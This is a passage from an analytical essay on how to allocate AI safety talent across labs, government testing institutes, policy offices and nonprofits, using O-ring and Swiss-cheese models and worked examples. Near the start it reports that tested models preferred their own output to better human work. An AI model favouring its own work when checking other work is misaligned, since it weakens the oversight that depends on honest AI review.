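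In the follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem if a team wants AI to check AI. But the gap may close quickly, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, 17 points above the best models in the October report.

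In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test compared the models with only one human method, so it gives only a rough idea of how inventive they are.

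METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

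The two sets of findings are compatible because Epoch asked whether AI could do a whole task without help, while METR looked at a company where people and AI work together. An AI system that can't finish a project alone can still save its users a great deal of time. METR also measured progress on tasks with clear goals, where it is easy to tell whether a change has helped. A safety team can use AI in the same way to make a monitor catch more dangerous actions in a fixed test. AI will be less help in deciding whether the test resembles anything that could happen in practice.

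Working faster doesn't always increase the value of the work by as much. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools had made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are self-reported, and METR gave reasons to doubt their size. Still, we would expect a gap like this if AI speeds up some tasks and leaves others as bottlenecks.

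### The skills that become scarce

If AI takes over more of the coding and routine analysis, safety teams will most need people who can choose important questions, notice when a surprising result comes from a flaw in the experiment, and decide which findings matter. They will also need people who can design checks that don't rely on the judgement of the AI that did the work. People who write excellent code but rarely question results will be less scarce than before.

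When one researcher and several AI systems can run an entire experiment, fewer steps pass from person to person. This favours spreading strong people across projects, because two excellent researchers can each lead a project instead of sharing one and still check each other's results.

It also makes the superstar model more relevant within a team. A researcher with good judgement can direct far more AI systems than human assistants, so a small advantage in choosing questions can affect many experiments. Suppose a team can run 100 experiments, and one researcher's ideas succeed 12% of the time while another's succeed 10%. If the better researcher gets 80 experiments and the other gets 20, the team has 11.6 successes on average, compared with 11 with an equal split. The gain is small, and it disappears if the better researcher runs out of good ideas or can't check that many results. A team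 should therefore give its best researcher more computing power only while they can keep up with what the AI systems produce.

Junior researchers may learn less, because AI is taking over the work they used to learn from. If judgement comes partly from running experiments and finding one's own mistakes, a team that automates all of that work will save time now but have fewer people who can check its results later. The team could avoid this by having new researchers run some experiments themselves, even when an AI system would be faster.

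## Should safety researchers gather at one AI company?

Several AI companies have safety teams, so a strong safety researcher with two offers has to decide whether to join the company where many of their peers already work. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu (2024) suggested that too many were choosing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. His post started a long discussion that included some Google DeepMind employees.

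### The case for Google DeepMind

Mark Xu thought Google DeepMind might well build the smartest models, because it has many talented people and many computers. Safety researchers should therefore want it to have a strong safety department. This is the superstar argument for putting good people where the stakes are highest. The argument applies to whichever company is ahead, so it favours Google DeepMind less clearly now that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is among the strongest models. It can also be a reason to gather. In the earlier example of backup tasks, the two strong people should join the same company if its models are more than four times as dangerous as the other company's.

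Anthropic also rented its computers from companies such as Amazon. If Amazon started a rival project and stopped renting out most of its machines, Anthropic could be in trouble, and so could the safety researchers who depended on it.

Xu's other reasons concern how researchers choose where to work. Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it more pleasant for the average safety researcher, which may draw in more people than would be best for the field. Xu had heard that many joined without considering Google DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. Others may have chosen Anthropic for its location, since Google DeepMind had only recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cowgill and colleagues found a similar conflict inside one organisation, between staff preferences and the best arrangement.

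Xu acknowledged that safety work at Google DeepMind involves more politics and bureaucracy, so a researcher there might get less done. He thought this mattered most for people who do good mainly through their own research, and he doubted that most researchers fit that description.

### The case for Anthropic

One reader replied that gathering many strong safety researchers in one place may have compounding returns, because they can work together, learn from each other and give each other feedback. The evidence from universities suggests that being in one place matters more for junior researchers than for established ones. A shared employer may matter more at AI companies than at universities, since staff often can't show outsiders unreleased models or internal code. But it isn't always necessary, as the owl experiment had nine authors from six organisations.

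The same reader guessed that Anthropic gave each safety researcher more computing power. That advantage could shrink as more researchers join to get it. If a company can pay for 100 experiments a month, 20 researchers can run five each, but 25 can run only four each unless the budget grows.

The reader also thought Anthropic would be easier to influence because it was smaller and less bureaucratic. Another reader, Ray, had spent tens of hours learning about the safety cultures of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and trying to influence them. Ray thought neither culture was good enough, but Anthropic seemed close enough to become "the one actually good scaling lab", meaning a company that builds ever larger models, while Google DeepMind seemed too flawed to fix. To meet Ray's standard, Anthropic would have to explain publicly why the danger from AI is so hard to deal with, and be willing in some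 circumstances to argue for a worldwide shutdown lasting 20 years or more.

If researchers can influence a company only when enough of them work there, that favours gathering until they reach that threshold. Suppose a company changes course only when at least 40 respected researchers press it to, and there are 60 such researchers in total. Thirty at each of two companies would change neither, while 40 at one company would change it and leave 20 free to work elsewhere. With 80 researchers, an even split would change both. Nobody knows where the real thresholds are, and they probably rise as a company grows. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026 and had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

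The number of safety researchers at a company may matter less than who they are. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If a few hard-to-replace researchers have most of the influence, each company needs some of them, and the hundredth safety researcher at any one company adds little.

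Some readers defended Google DeepMind too. One thought it had done more than Anthropic on international coordination, and that most people overestimated how much better Anthropic was on safety. This reader added that Google ultimately controls the lab, so the opinions of the lab's leaders may not matter much. Another pointed out that published safety research is useful wherever people do it. Ray accepted that research at Google DeepMind might be fine, but thought Xu was asking where a researcher's presence would do good beyond the research itself.

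### How many have already gathered at Anthropic?

In a later online discussion, someone who had kept spreadsheets of the field for years guessed that Anthropic employed about 55% of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism, and had checked the number with several others. They got a higher figure by listing organisations with full-time safety staff, but thought this overcounted Anthropic. Another participant doubted that the share was above half, especially if it included people outside technical work.

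"Talent-weighted" means that stronger people count for more, and the result depends heavily on the weights. If each person at Anthropic counted as much as four people elsewhere, Anthropic could reach 55% with less than a quarter of the people. The person who made the estimate didn't give the weights, so nobody else can check it.

Anthropic has hired many experienced people. Someone who hires for METR, the independent evaluator, listed from memory 30 Anthropic employees who had worked on technical safety elsewhere, most for several years, and expected to be wrong about roughly two. The company also hires people who aren't technical researchers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes leaving a large funder of safety work to help design Claude's character.

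By one headcount, however, Anthropic had at most about 46% of the full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote in March that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among the four companies' more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

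The two estimates don't contradict each other, because one covers only effective altruists and gives more weight to stronger people. The headcount is rough. Olson's method isn't public, and a "safety" job could be anything from studying a model's internal workings to handling complaints about abusive content. The companies have also changed since March. Fore (2026) put Anthropic's staff at more than 2,500 in August, half of Nolan's figure for November.

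### O-ring or Swiss cheese?

One reader, kave, thought the answer to Xu depended on whether safety at an AI company is "more of an O-ring process or a swiss-cheese process". Keeping a powerful model safe takes several kinds of work, such as testing it, protecting it from thieves, monitoring its use and persuading the company's leaders to act on bad news. In an O-ring process, a failure in any of these can ruin the rest. In a Swiss-cheese process, the safeguards back each other up like stacked slices of cheese, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up.

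kave added that somebody who believes in the O-ring version might be less keen to work at any of these companies. Suppose a new researcher raises the chance that testing works from 60% to 90%. If everything else at the company works 80% of the time, the company's chance of success rises by 24 percentage points. If everything else works only 20% of the time, it rises by six.

Most companies probably have some of each. If two separate teams monitor an alarm, each backs up the other, but both are useless if nobody has the authority to switch the model off. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Nuclear plants rely on several layers of protection, so if he is right, AI companies need more layers than they have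 now, as in the Swiss cheese model.

The answer also depends on how many companies have to succeed at making their AI safe. If any company's AI could cause a catastrophe, all of them have to succeed. If one company with safe and powerful AI could protect everyone, or show the others what to do, one success may be enough.

In the example below, two companies each employ two of the same four people as before, whose skills are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Each person's skill is their chance of doing their part of the safety work successfully. The figures are the chances of a good outcome.

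| Inside each company | Companies that must succeed | Both strong people at one company | One strong person at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring | Both | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| Swiss cheese | Both | 0.832 | 0.922 |
| O-ring | At least one | 0.878 | 0.788 |
| Swiss cheese | At least one | 0.998 | 0.998 |

In the third row, for example, if the strong people gather, the stronger company succeeds 81% of the time and the weaker one 36%, so both fail 0.19 × 0.64 = 12.2% of the time. If the strong people separate, each company succeeds 54% of the time, and both fail 21.2% of the time.

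The arrangement makes no difference in the first row, where all four people have to succeed, or in the last row, where all four have to fail before anything goes wrong. Gathering is better only when safety is an O-ring process and one good company is enough, which is roughly what Ray hoped for. Spreading is better only when safeguards back each other up and both companies must succeed. That is closer to the position of a member of Google DeepMind's alignment team, who told readers it was important for every lab to have a good safety team.

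Real companies already have safety staff, which strengthens Xu's case if safety is like Swiss cheese. Suppose each person independently misses 40% of dangers, and one company has five people while another has two. A sixth person at the first company would cut the share of dangers that everyone there misses from 1% to 0.4%, while a third person at the second would cut it from 16% to 6.4%. In an O-ring company, an extra person helps only by doing a necessary job that nobody is doing, or by doing one better than the person who has it now.

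### Would other companies copy a good one?

One good company is enough only if the others learn from it in time. Let *c* be the chance that a company that would otherwise fail copies a successful one before it is too late. In the illustration, gathering raises the chance of a good outcome by 9 × *c* percentage points if safety is an O-ring process, while spreading raises it by 9 × (1 − *c*) points if safety is like Swiss cheese.

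A researcher may not know which kind of process it is. If *p* is the chance that it is an O-ring process, gathering is better on average when

*p* + *c* > 1

For example, someone who thinks both chances are 40% should favour spreading, while someone who thinks both are 60% should favour gathering. The rule doesn't depend on the four people's exact skills, but it assumes that the two companies are equally important and that *p* and *c* don't affect each other.

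Anthropic's strategy depends on *c* being high. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Critics doubt it can lead one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* describes a letter in which Shaya Zarkesh argued to his former colleagues at Anthropic that the company can't easily lead by example after alienating the people it wants to influence.

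Safety methods can also spread through publications and shared standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If the body works, it would raise *c* without anyone changing jobs. But a standard mostly helps with safeguards that people can write down. It would do less for a company that lacks people who can spot dangers the standard doesn't mention.

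Supporting the most careful company can also change how its rivals behave. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the effects of subsidising one of several competing developers. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. In many versions of the model where developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less concerned one is better, because the more concerned one is less willing to sacrifice safety to keep up.

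A talented recruit helps a company much as a subsidy does, so it matters how far Anthropic leads on safety as well as whether it leads. The comparison is imperfect because a company can use subsidized computing power to make models stronger as well as safer, while a safety researcher mostly does safety work. But safety research can also improve a company's products, and Xu also expected people to consider how much joining a company would strengthen it.

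### When the least careful company decides the outcome

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction in 1983 between two kinds of public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. The smallest contribution determines the amount of a weakest-link good, and the largest determines the amount of a best-shot good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with city walls. A city's safety may depend on the lowest point of the wall if it has one wall of uneven height, but only on the highest wall if it has several.

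The table isn't quite the same, because a badly staffed company might succeed by luck while a better one fails. Suppose the numbers instead measure the quality of each company's safeguards. Someone who wants an AI system's help to make a weapon will use the model with the weakest protection. With O-ring companies, the weakest protection has a quality of 0.36 if the strong people gather and 0.54 if they separate. With Swiss-cheese companies, it is 0.84 if they gather and 0.96 if they separate. So when only the worst company counts, separating is better for both kinds of company. When only the best one counts, gathering is better for both, with a quality of 0.81 instead of 0.54 for O-ring companies and 0.99 instead of 0.96 for Swiss-cheese ones.

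If overall safety depends on the least safe company, Xu's argument would imply that researchers should join companies like xAI rather than Google DeepMind, if xAI's safety team really is only two or three people. They would also need the company's leaders to listen to them, because a researcher who can't get a dangerous release delayed hasn't made the company safer.

Companies may also do less if they expect someone else to solve the problem. In Varian's model, each participant chooses how much effort to make. If only the best contribution counts, one participant makes all the effort and the rest rely on it. If the weakest contribution counts, nobody has a reason to do more than the participant with the least to gain relative to the cost of effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments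 with people and found the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

If AI companies behave similarly, gathering researchers at Anthropic could lead rivals to spend less on safety research and wait to copy the results. The experiments are only weak evidence of this, because AI companies also face regulators, customers and employees who care how much safety work they do.

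### Shared blind spots

All these calculations assume that people make mistakes independently, which is unlikely for people who trained together and read the same work. aog argued that close intellectual scenes make new ideas more likely because their members share a framework in which unusual ideas make sense. One of aog's examples was a group focused on practical technical methods around Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the shared research centre Constellation. But a shared framework could also lead all of them to miss the same danger.

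Moving to another company doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose all four people in the illustration come from the same scene, and there is a 10% chance of a danger that nobody from that scene would notice. In the Swiss-cheese row where both companies must succeed, the chance of success falls from 0.832 to 0.748 if they gather and from 0.922 to 0.829 if they spread out. Spreading out keeps most of its advantage, but neither arrangement can have more than a 90% chance of success. To remove that limit, the companies would have to hire some people with different training.

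### Depending on one employer

An employer can also change its mind about safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams. In October, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that three former employees believed OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI disputed this and said they had mishandled sensitive information.

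Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of closing their safety team in a given year, independently of each other. If all the best researchers work at one company, there is a 10% chance that they all lose their jobs. If they are split equally, that chance falls to 1%, but there is an 18% chance that exactly half do. The average number of jobs lost is the same either way. Spreading researchers out is safer if losing all of them would be more than twice as bad as losing half. That seems likely, because the remaining half could hire some of the others and continue their work.

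Owning shares in the company also makes researchers dependent on it. Before Anthropic went public, Fore reported that its leaders seemed worried about staff putting money ahead of the mission. Pledging shares to charity only partly removes the conflict, because the employee's favourite causes then benefit when the company does well. If most of the people who could judge Anthropic's safety work own shares in it, outsiders have a reason to discount their opinion even when it is correct.

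### Who checks the company from outside?

Mark Xu thought that choosing between Anthropic and Google DeepMind was probably less important than choosing between an AI company and somewhere else, such as a government institute or METR. He warned that if AI causes a serious but survivable disaster, the public might see former company staff as "corrupted", much as some climate campaigners see people who worked for oil companies. A reader replied that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all moved from AI companies to influential jobs in government or nonprofits. Xu answered that he didn't think people saw current safety teams that way, but was worried about the future. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* goes further and urges the company's safety researchers to leave now.

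*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by someone who works at a software company, accepts that researchers who study a model's internal workings need access that mostly exists at the AI companies. But it argues that most safety work should happen where people use AI, such as in banks and hospitals, because a model that behaves well in testing can still do harm when somebody connects it to real data and gives it new permissions. It cites American banking guidance from 2011, which makes each bank responsible for the risks of the models it uses, even those built by another firm. The guidance also requires each model to be tested by people independent of its builders and owners.

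A reviewer with different training and a different employer can add more than another strong insider. Suppose two researchers at one company each catch 90% of dangers but always miss the same ones, so the company misses 10%. Adding a third insider who misses the same dangers wouldn't help, but an outsider who catches 60% of what the insiders miss would cut that to 4%, even if the outsider were less capable overall.

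Outside organisations may not have to compete with AI companies for the same people. The person who hires for METR said only two or three of its staff had been doing full-time technical safety work before they joined. Someone else disputed how much this showed, because they recognised about half of the staff as people who had spent years around AI safety. But even excellent outsiders can check only what a company lets them see, and may not be free to publish all of it, as METR found at Anthropic. A few trusted people inside each company could help by arguing for outsiders' access.

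## Which model fits a policy office?

Policy offices turn knowledge about AI into laws, rules and government decisions, and they vary a lot. A legislator or minister may have only one adviser who works on AI. A government testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employs technical staff to examine AI companies' models. A think tank publishes research and proposals that it hopes officials will use.

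| Office | What multiplies | What adds |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator's or minister's office | The quality of the advice and the politician's power to act on it | Support from separate offices |
| Government testing body | Access to models, sound tests and officials who act on the results | Tests of separate dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons |
| Think tank | A proposal's technical accuracy and its practicality | Separate proposals |

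### When a bill passes through many offices

A bill or regulation usually needs drafting, legal review, negotiation and sign-off, often in different offices. A failure at any stage can stop it, so the process resembles O-ring production. Suppose a different office handles each of the four stages, and a bill has a 60% chance of getting through each one in good shape. Its chance of getting through all four is 13%. If one office hires somebody who raises the chance at its stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to 19%. If all four offices do so, it rises to 66%.

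No single employer can hire for all four stages, but a funder can support people in several. Even in different offices, four strong people are a team in the O-ring sense if they all work on the same bill. With four such bills, an average of 1.04 succeed if all the strong people work on the same one, compared with 0.78 if each works on a different one.

Some stages also serve many bills. If ten offices each draft a bill, one legal team reviews them all, and each stage goes well 60% of the time, 3.6 bills succeed on average. Raising one drafting office's chance to 90% adds 0.18 bills, while raising the legal team's chance to 90% adds 1.8. A strong person might therefore do more good in an obscure review office than on the staff of a well-known politician.

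But the O-ring model leaves out opposition. Everyone in the firms in Kremer's model wants the product to work, whereas a politician may block a bill on purpose, and a skilled adviser will help them block it. Supporters can also repair a bad draft later or try again the next year. As with experiments, the more mistakes people can fix, the less they gain by putting all the strongest people on one project.

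### How much difference does one official make?

Several studies measure how much individual officials matter. None is about AI policy, and most cover work that is much easier to measure than the quality of a law.

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) uses data on 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. Procurement officers managed online auctions through which schools, hospitals and ministries bought standard goods. The average officer worked with about five organisations, and the average organisation with about five officers, so the researchers could see how prices changed when an organisation worked with a different officer.

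Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices for the same goods, with each accounting for about half of that, so a strong officer in a badly run organisation controls only part of the result. If the worst quarter of buyers had done as well as those at the 75th percentile, the government would have saved about 12% of its spending, or $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, cost overruns and other problems, so they don't seem to have saved money by accepting worse service.

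Best and colleagues also studied a rule that favoured Russian goods. When a seller of foreign goods won an auction that had also attracted Russian goods, the government paid only 85% of the winning bid. The rule saved 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, but only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Weak officials had been attracting few bidders, and the rule encouraged more Russian firms to take part. In this case, a well-chosen rule and a skilled official were substitutes. People who draft AI laws should therefore find out who will apply them, since the best rule may depend on how strong the agency is.

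### Should the best officials go to the weakest offices?

As Adhvaryu and colleagues noted, Italy's social security agency tends to put its better managers in weaker offices. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, estimated how much productivity the agency loses as a result. She measured how many claims each office processed per worker, giving more weight to claims that take longer, and tracked how this changed when managers moved. A manager one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly 84% of managers) raised an office's productivity by 10%.

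The working-paper version, Fenizia (2020), covers 851 managers and 494 offices between 2011 and 2017. It shows that most of the gain came from offices needing fewer workers. When a better manager arrived, older staff retired, perhaps because they lost their more prestigious and better-paid tasks. If the new manager was 10% better than the old one, staff numbers fell by 4.9% within six quarters. Output rose by 1.7%, though that increase could be due to chance.

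Fenizia then estimated how much the agency's productivity would rise under different policies.

| Policy | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| Assign managers to offices at random | 2% |
| Replace the worst fifth of managers with average ones | 2.9% |
| Send the best managers to the largest and most productive offices | At least 6.9% |
| Replace the worst fifth and reassign the rest | At least 7.4% |

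These figures are based on the assumption that a good manager raises productivity by the same percentage everywhere, so the gain comes from putting the best managers where the stakes are highest, as in the superstar model. Fenizia tested this assumption by letting every combination of manager and office have its own effect, which hardly improved the fit to the data.

The 6.9% is an estimate from a model, and much of it might come from having fewer staff rather than processing more claims. A smaller workforce would be little use to an AI policy office with three staff. In a 2024 follow-up, Fenizia found that reassigning managers would narrow the gaps between regions but widen those between offices, a drawback for an agency that owes everyone an acceptable service. Managers also don't matter everywhere. Fenizia cites Janke, Propper and Sadun, who found that the chief executives of large English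 public hospitals had no effect on their hospitals' performance.

The World Bank lends to poorer countries and rates each finished project from 1 to 6. *Bureaucrat Allocation in the Public Sector* (Limodio, 2020) covers 3,385 of these projects, run by 715 managers in 127 countries. Limodio used managers' moves between countries to estimate how much each manager and each country contributed to the ratings. Better managers tended to work in countries where projects did worse, with a correlation of −0.16.

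Part of that correlation may be estimation error. If a manager's estimate is too high by chance, the estimates for her countries tend to be too low. Such errors are likely here because some managers had only three projects. Fenizia corrected for this problem and still found that better Italian managers ran weaker offices. Limodio's most convincing result is that weak countries received even better managers after natural disasters, which is harder to explain by this kind of error. But the study describes how the bank assigns people, and doesn't show that another arrangement would do worse.

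*Individuals in Institutions* (Clark, Dolan and Hanson, 2025) presents a model in which the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund send their best staff to their most important member countries to win those countries' cooperation. This model and Limodio's finding can both be true, since some important countries also have poor results. Someone placing AI experts in government has a similar choice between a powerful ministry that already understands AI and a less powerful one that doesn't.

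### One expert in each legislator's office

Some fellowships spread experts across employers. TechCongress places people with technical backgrounds with members and committees of the US Congress. The Horizon Fellowship places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A host office typically gets one fellow.

This makes sense if most offices have no expert. Suppose one expert notices 60% of the serious flaws in the AI bills that reach an office, and two who work independently notice 84%. The second expert then adds 24 percentage points in the first expert's office, but 60 in an office with no expert. Both should work in the same office only if noticing a flaw there is worth more than 2.5 times as much as noticing one in the other office. That could easily be true if one legislator chairs the committee that writes AI bills and the other has no role in them.

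Even excellent advice has no effect if the politician ignores it or has no power to act on it. Votes from different offices add up, but a bill needs a majority, so persuading one more legislator changes the result only when the vote is close. A fellowship that simply tries to reach as many offices as possible will overlook whether each politician would listen and could act, and whether one more vote would change the result.

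Research on the US Congress suggests that staff affect lawmaking. Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman (2020) found that members of the House of Representatives with more experienced legislative staff were more effective lawmakers, but effective members may find it easier to keep experienced staff. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) found that members who had employed the same important staffer at different times were more alike in their effectiveness and votes than one would otherwise expect. This could mean that staff carry skills and opinions between offices, or that they choose to work for similar politicians.

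The first of these findings, about experience of making laws, is also an argument against short fellowships. A machine-learning researcher who arrives for a year doesn't have that experience, and the fellowship may be nearly over by the time they've learned how to get an amendment into a bill. A fellow who stays on as permanent staff is therefore worth much more than one who goes back to research.

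A lone expert also has nobody nearby who can spot their mistakes. If the only person in the office who understands AI is wrong about what a model can do, the error may go straight into a speech or a bill. Fellows can ask each other for help, but they may not be allowed to share confidential drafts.

Where an official has ties also matters. *Organization of the State* (2021) links survey data on the performance of 1,472 elite Indian civil servants to their careers between 1975 and 2005. An allocation rule sent some of them to their home states for reasons unrelated to their ability. People considered these officials less effective, and they were more likely to be suspended. The effects were concentrated in more corrupt states and in cohorts with more home-state officers, which suggests that local connections were part of the problem. The comparison with AI is loose, but a fellow who hopes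 to work for an AI company afterwards also has ties that could affect their advice.

### Gathering experts in a testing institute

The UK government has gathered many of its AI experts in the AI Security Institute. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, said in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute is still growing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that it would receive another £120 million. Its job board listed eight openings that month, although at least four only invited people to express an interest.

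Testing unreleased models requires the companies' cooperation, and a company is more likely to trust one secure institute than dozens of separate offices. The institute's teams can also share tools, such as its Inspect software for running tests. Like the owl experiments' shared procedure, that software could spoil every team's results if it had a flaw, so the best engineers should work on it. The best specialists can each lead a different set of tests.

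However good the tests are, somebody in government has to act on the results. Suppose five teams each produce a report that is worth 10 if ministers act on it, which they do 30% of the time. The expected total is 15. A strong researcher who takes over one team and makes its report worth 15 adds 1.5. If the same person instead works with ministers and raises the chance of action to 60% for every report, they add 15. In that case, the AI Security Institute would do best to spread its strong people across functions while keeping them in one organisation. Its website lists policy, operations and strategy teams alongside the technical ones, and has described its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the Prime Minister's AI adviser too.

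The institute's size and closeness to power seem to have helped it in November 2026. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and announced four principles for AI, including human control and independent checks on developers. He credited his intervention to the institute and also to conversations with AI companies and other leaders, so the letter may not have been decisive. An adviser working alone in a junior minister's office would probably have found it harder to get Burnham's attention.

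The American centre shows the risk of relying on one institution. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) called the centre "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

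If the centre's experts had worked in several agencies, a change at one of them would not have affected the others. But staff who report to the White House may get decisions faster, though they will find it harder to persuade outsiders that their tests are independent, especially if they don't publish them.

Departures can also spread within an institution. Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues (2025), in *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance*, studied Italy's 2014 cap on top public salaries. Managers affected by the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to leave. More of their colleagues then left too, particularly the high performers. The reform cut the cost of public employment by only 0.1% but lowered the productivity of public management by about 2%. A testing institute faces the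 same risk, because AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more.

### Different strengths in a think tank

A think tank can publish several proposals at once, and a poor one does little direct harm to the others. This favours giving each strong analyst a proposal to lead. But people working on the same proposal need different strengths. Suppose a technical expert writes a proposal that has a 90% chance of being technically sound but only a 30% chance of being practical enough for a government to adopt. The chance that it is both is 27%. A second technical expert who catches nine tenths of the first one's mistakes would raise that to about 30%. If a former government lawyer joined instead and increased the chance that the proposal is practical to 80%, the chance that it is both would be 72%.

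A good proposal can also reach far more offices than one adviser can, as in the superstar model. But officials receive more proposals than they can read, so a think tank often needs somebody inside government who recognises a good one and knows when to use it. A fellow in a legislator's office and an analyst at a think tank can therefore be complements even though they have different employers.

Offices may copy the think tank's mistakes along with its good ideas, so a legislator who asks a second office for its opinion may hear the same mistake again.

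## Which model fits a safety nonprofit?

A small safety nonprofit needs most of the functions of a large organisation but has far fewer people to perform them. If it has ten staff, six might do research while the other four handle fundraising, hiring, finance and communication, one each. If one of those four leaves or does badly, the others may not know how to do the job.

This looks like O-ring production, and Kremer's firm that loses 75% of its output through two weak support tasks could be a warning. But some failures cost a nonprofit much more than others. Suppose a function goes well with probability *q*, and when it goes badly it destroys a share *d* of the year's work. On average, the nonprofit keeps

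1 − *d*(1 − *q*)

of its work after that function, and the shares for all the functions multiply. If *d* is 1, this is Kremer's formula. If *d* is close to 0, the quality of the function hardly matters. The table shows what the nonprofit gains by replacing someone with a *q* of 0.6 with someone at 0.9, using made-up values of *d*.

| Function | Share of work lost if it goes badly | Gain from the better person |
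|---|---|---|
| Winning the main grant | All | 50% |
| Hiring | Half | 19% |
| Sending the newsletter | 5% | 1.5% |

Losing the main grant may close the organisation, but a late newsletter doesn't ruin a study. Savings make weak fundraising less dangerous because they give the nonprofit time to apply again if the first application fails.

One person's departure can also damage several functions at once. *AI safety is maturing* (2026), based on eight interviews, describes young organisations whose leaders handle both research and operations. One interviewee worked at a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to piece them together by asking a chain of former staff. Written procedures would have been an easy backup. Another described people without an operations background running operations as if it were research, and producing work that needed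 correcting.

The interviews covered few technical research groups. The interviewers were also trying to move into AI safety as generalists, which may have made them quicker to see a problem. One small research organisation said operations hiring wasn't one of its main difficulties, since it had recently filled a post through a referral.

### Which functions can a nonprofit buy in?

Topaz and colleagues divide operations into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations, such as finance, legal work and HR, depend on professional expertise, so an experienced outsider usually doesn't need to know much about AI safety. Soft operations include running programmes, managing talent and general work across several functions. Topaz and colleagues think these jobs require commitment to the mission and enough knowledge of the field to spot opportunities an outsider would miss.

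Mistakes in hard operations can still be serious; for example, staff may leave if nobody pays them. But a nonprofit can buy reliable payroll and accounting, whereas McDonald's couldn't buy good enough beef in Russia. The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory of support for new organisations, lists fiscal sponsors, which handle financial administration for other people's projects. Two, BERI and Beacon, also offer operations or administrative support. One excellent accountant can serve many small nonprofits this way, so none of them needs to find its own.

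Readers disagreed more about soft operations. One, who did this work for a think tank covering dozens of subjects, thought that a good manager could learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, and that management was much harder to teach. Another pointed out that someone managing the production of a training course can hire an expert to write the content while they look after the budget, staff and deadlines.

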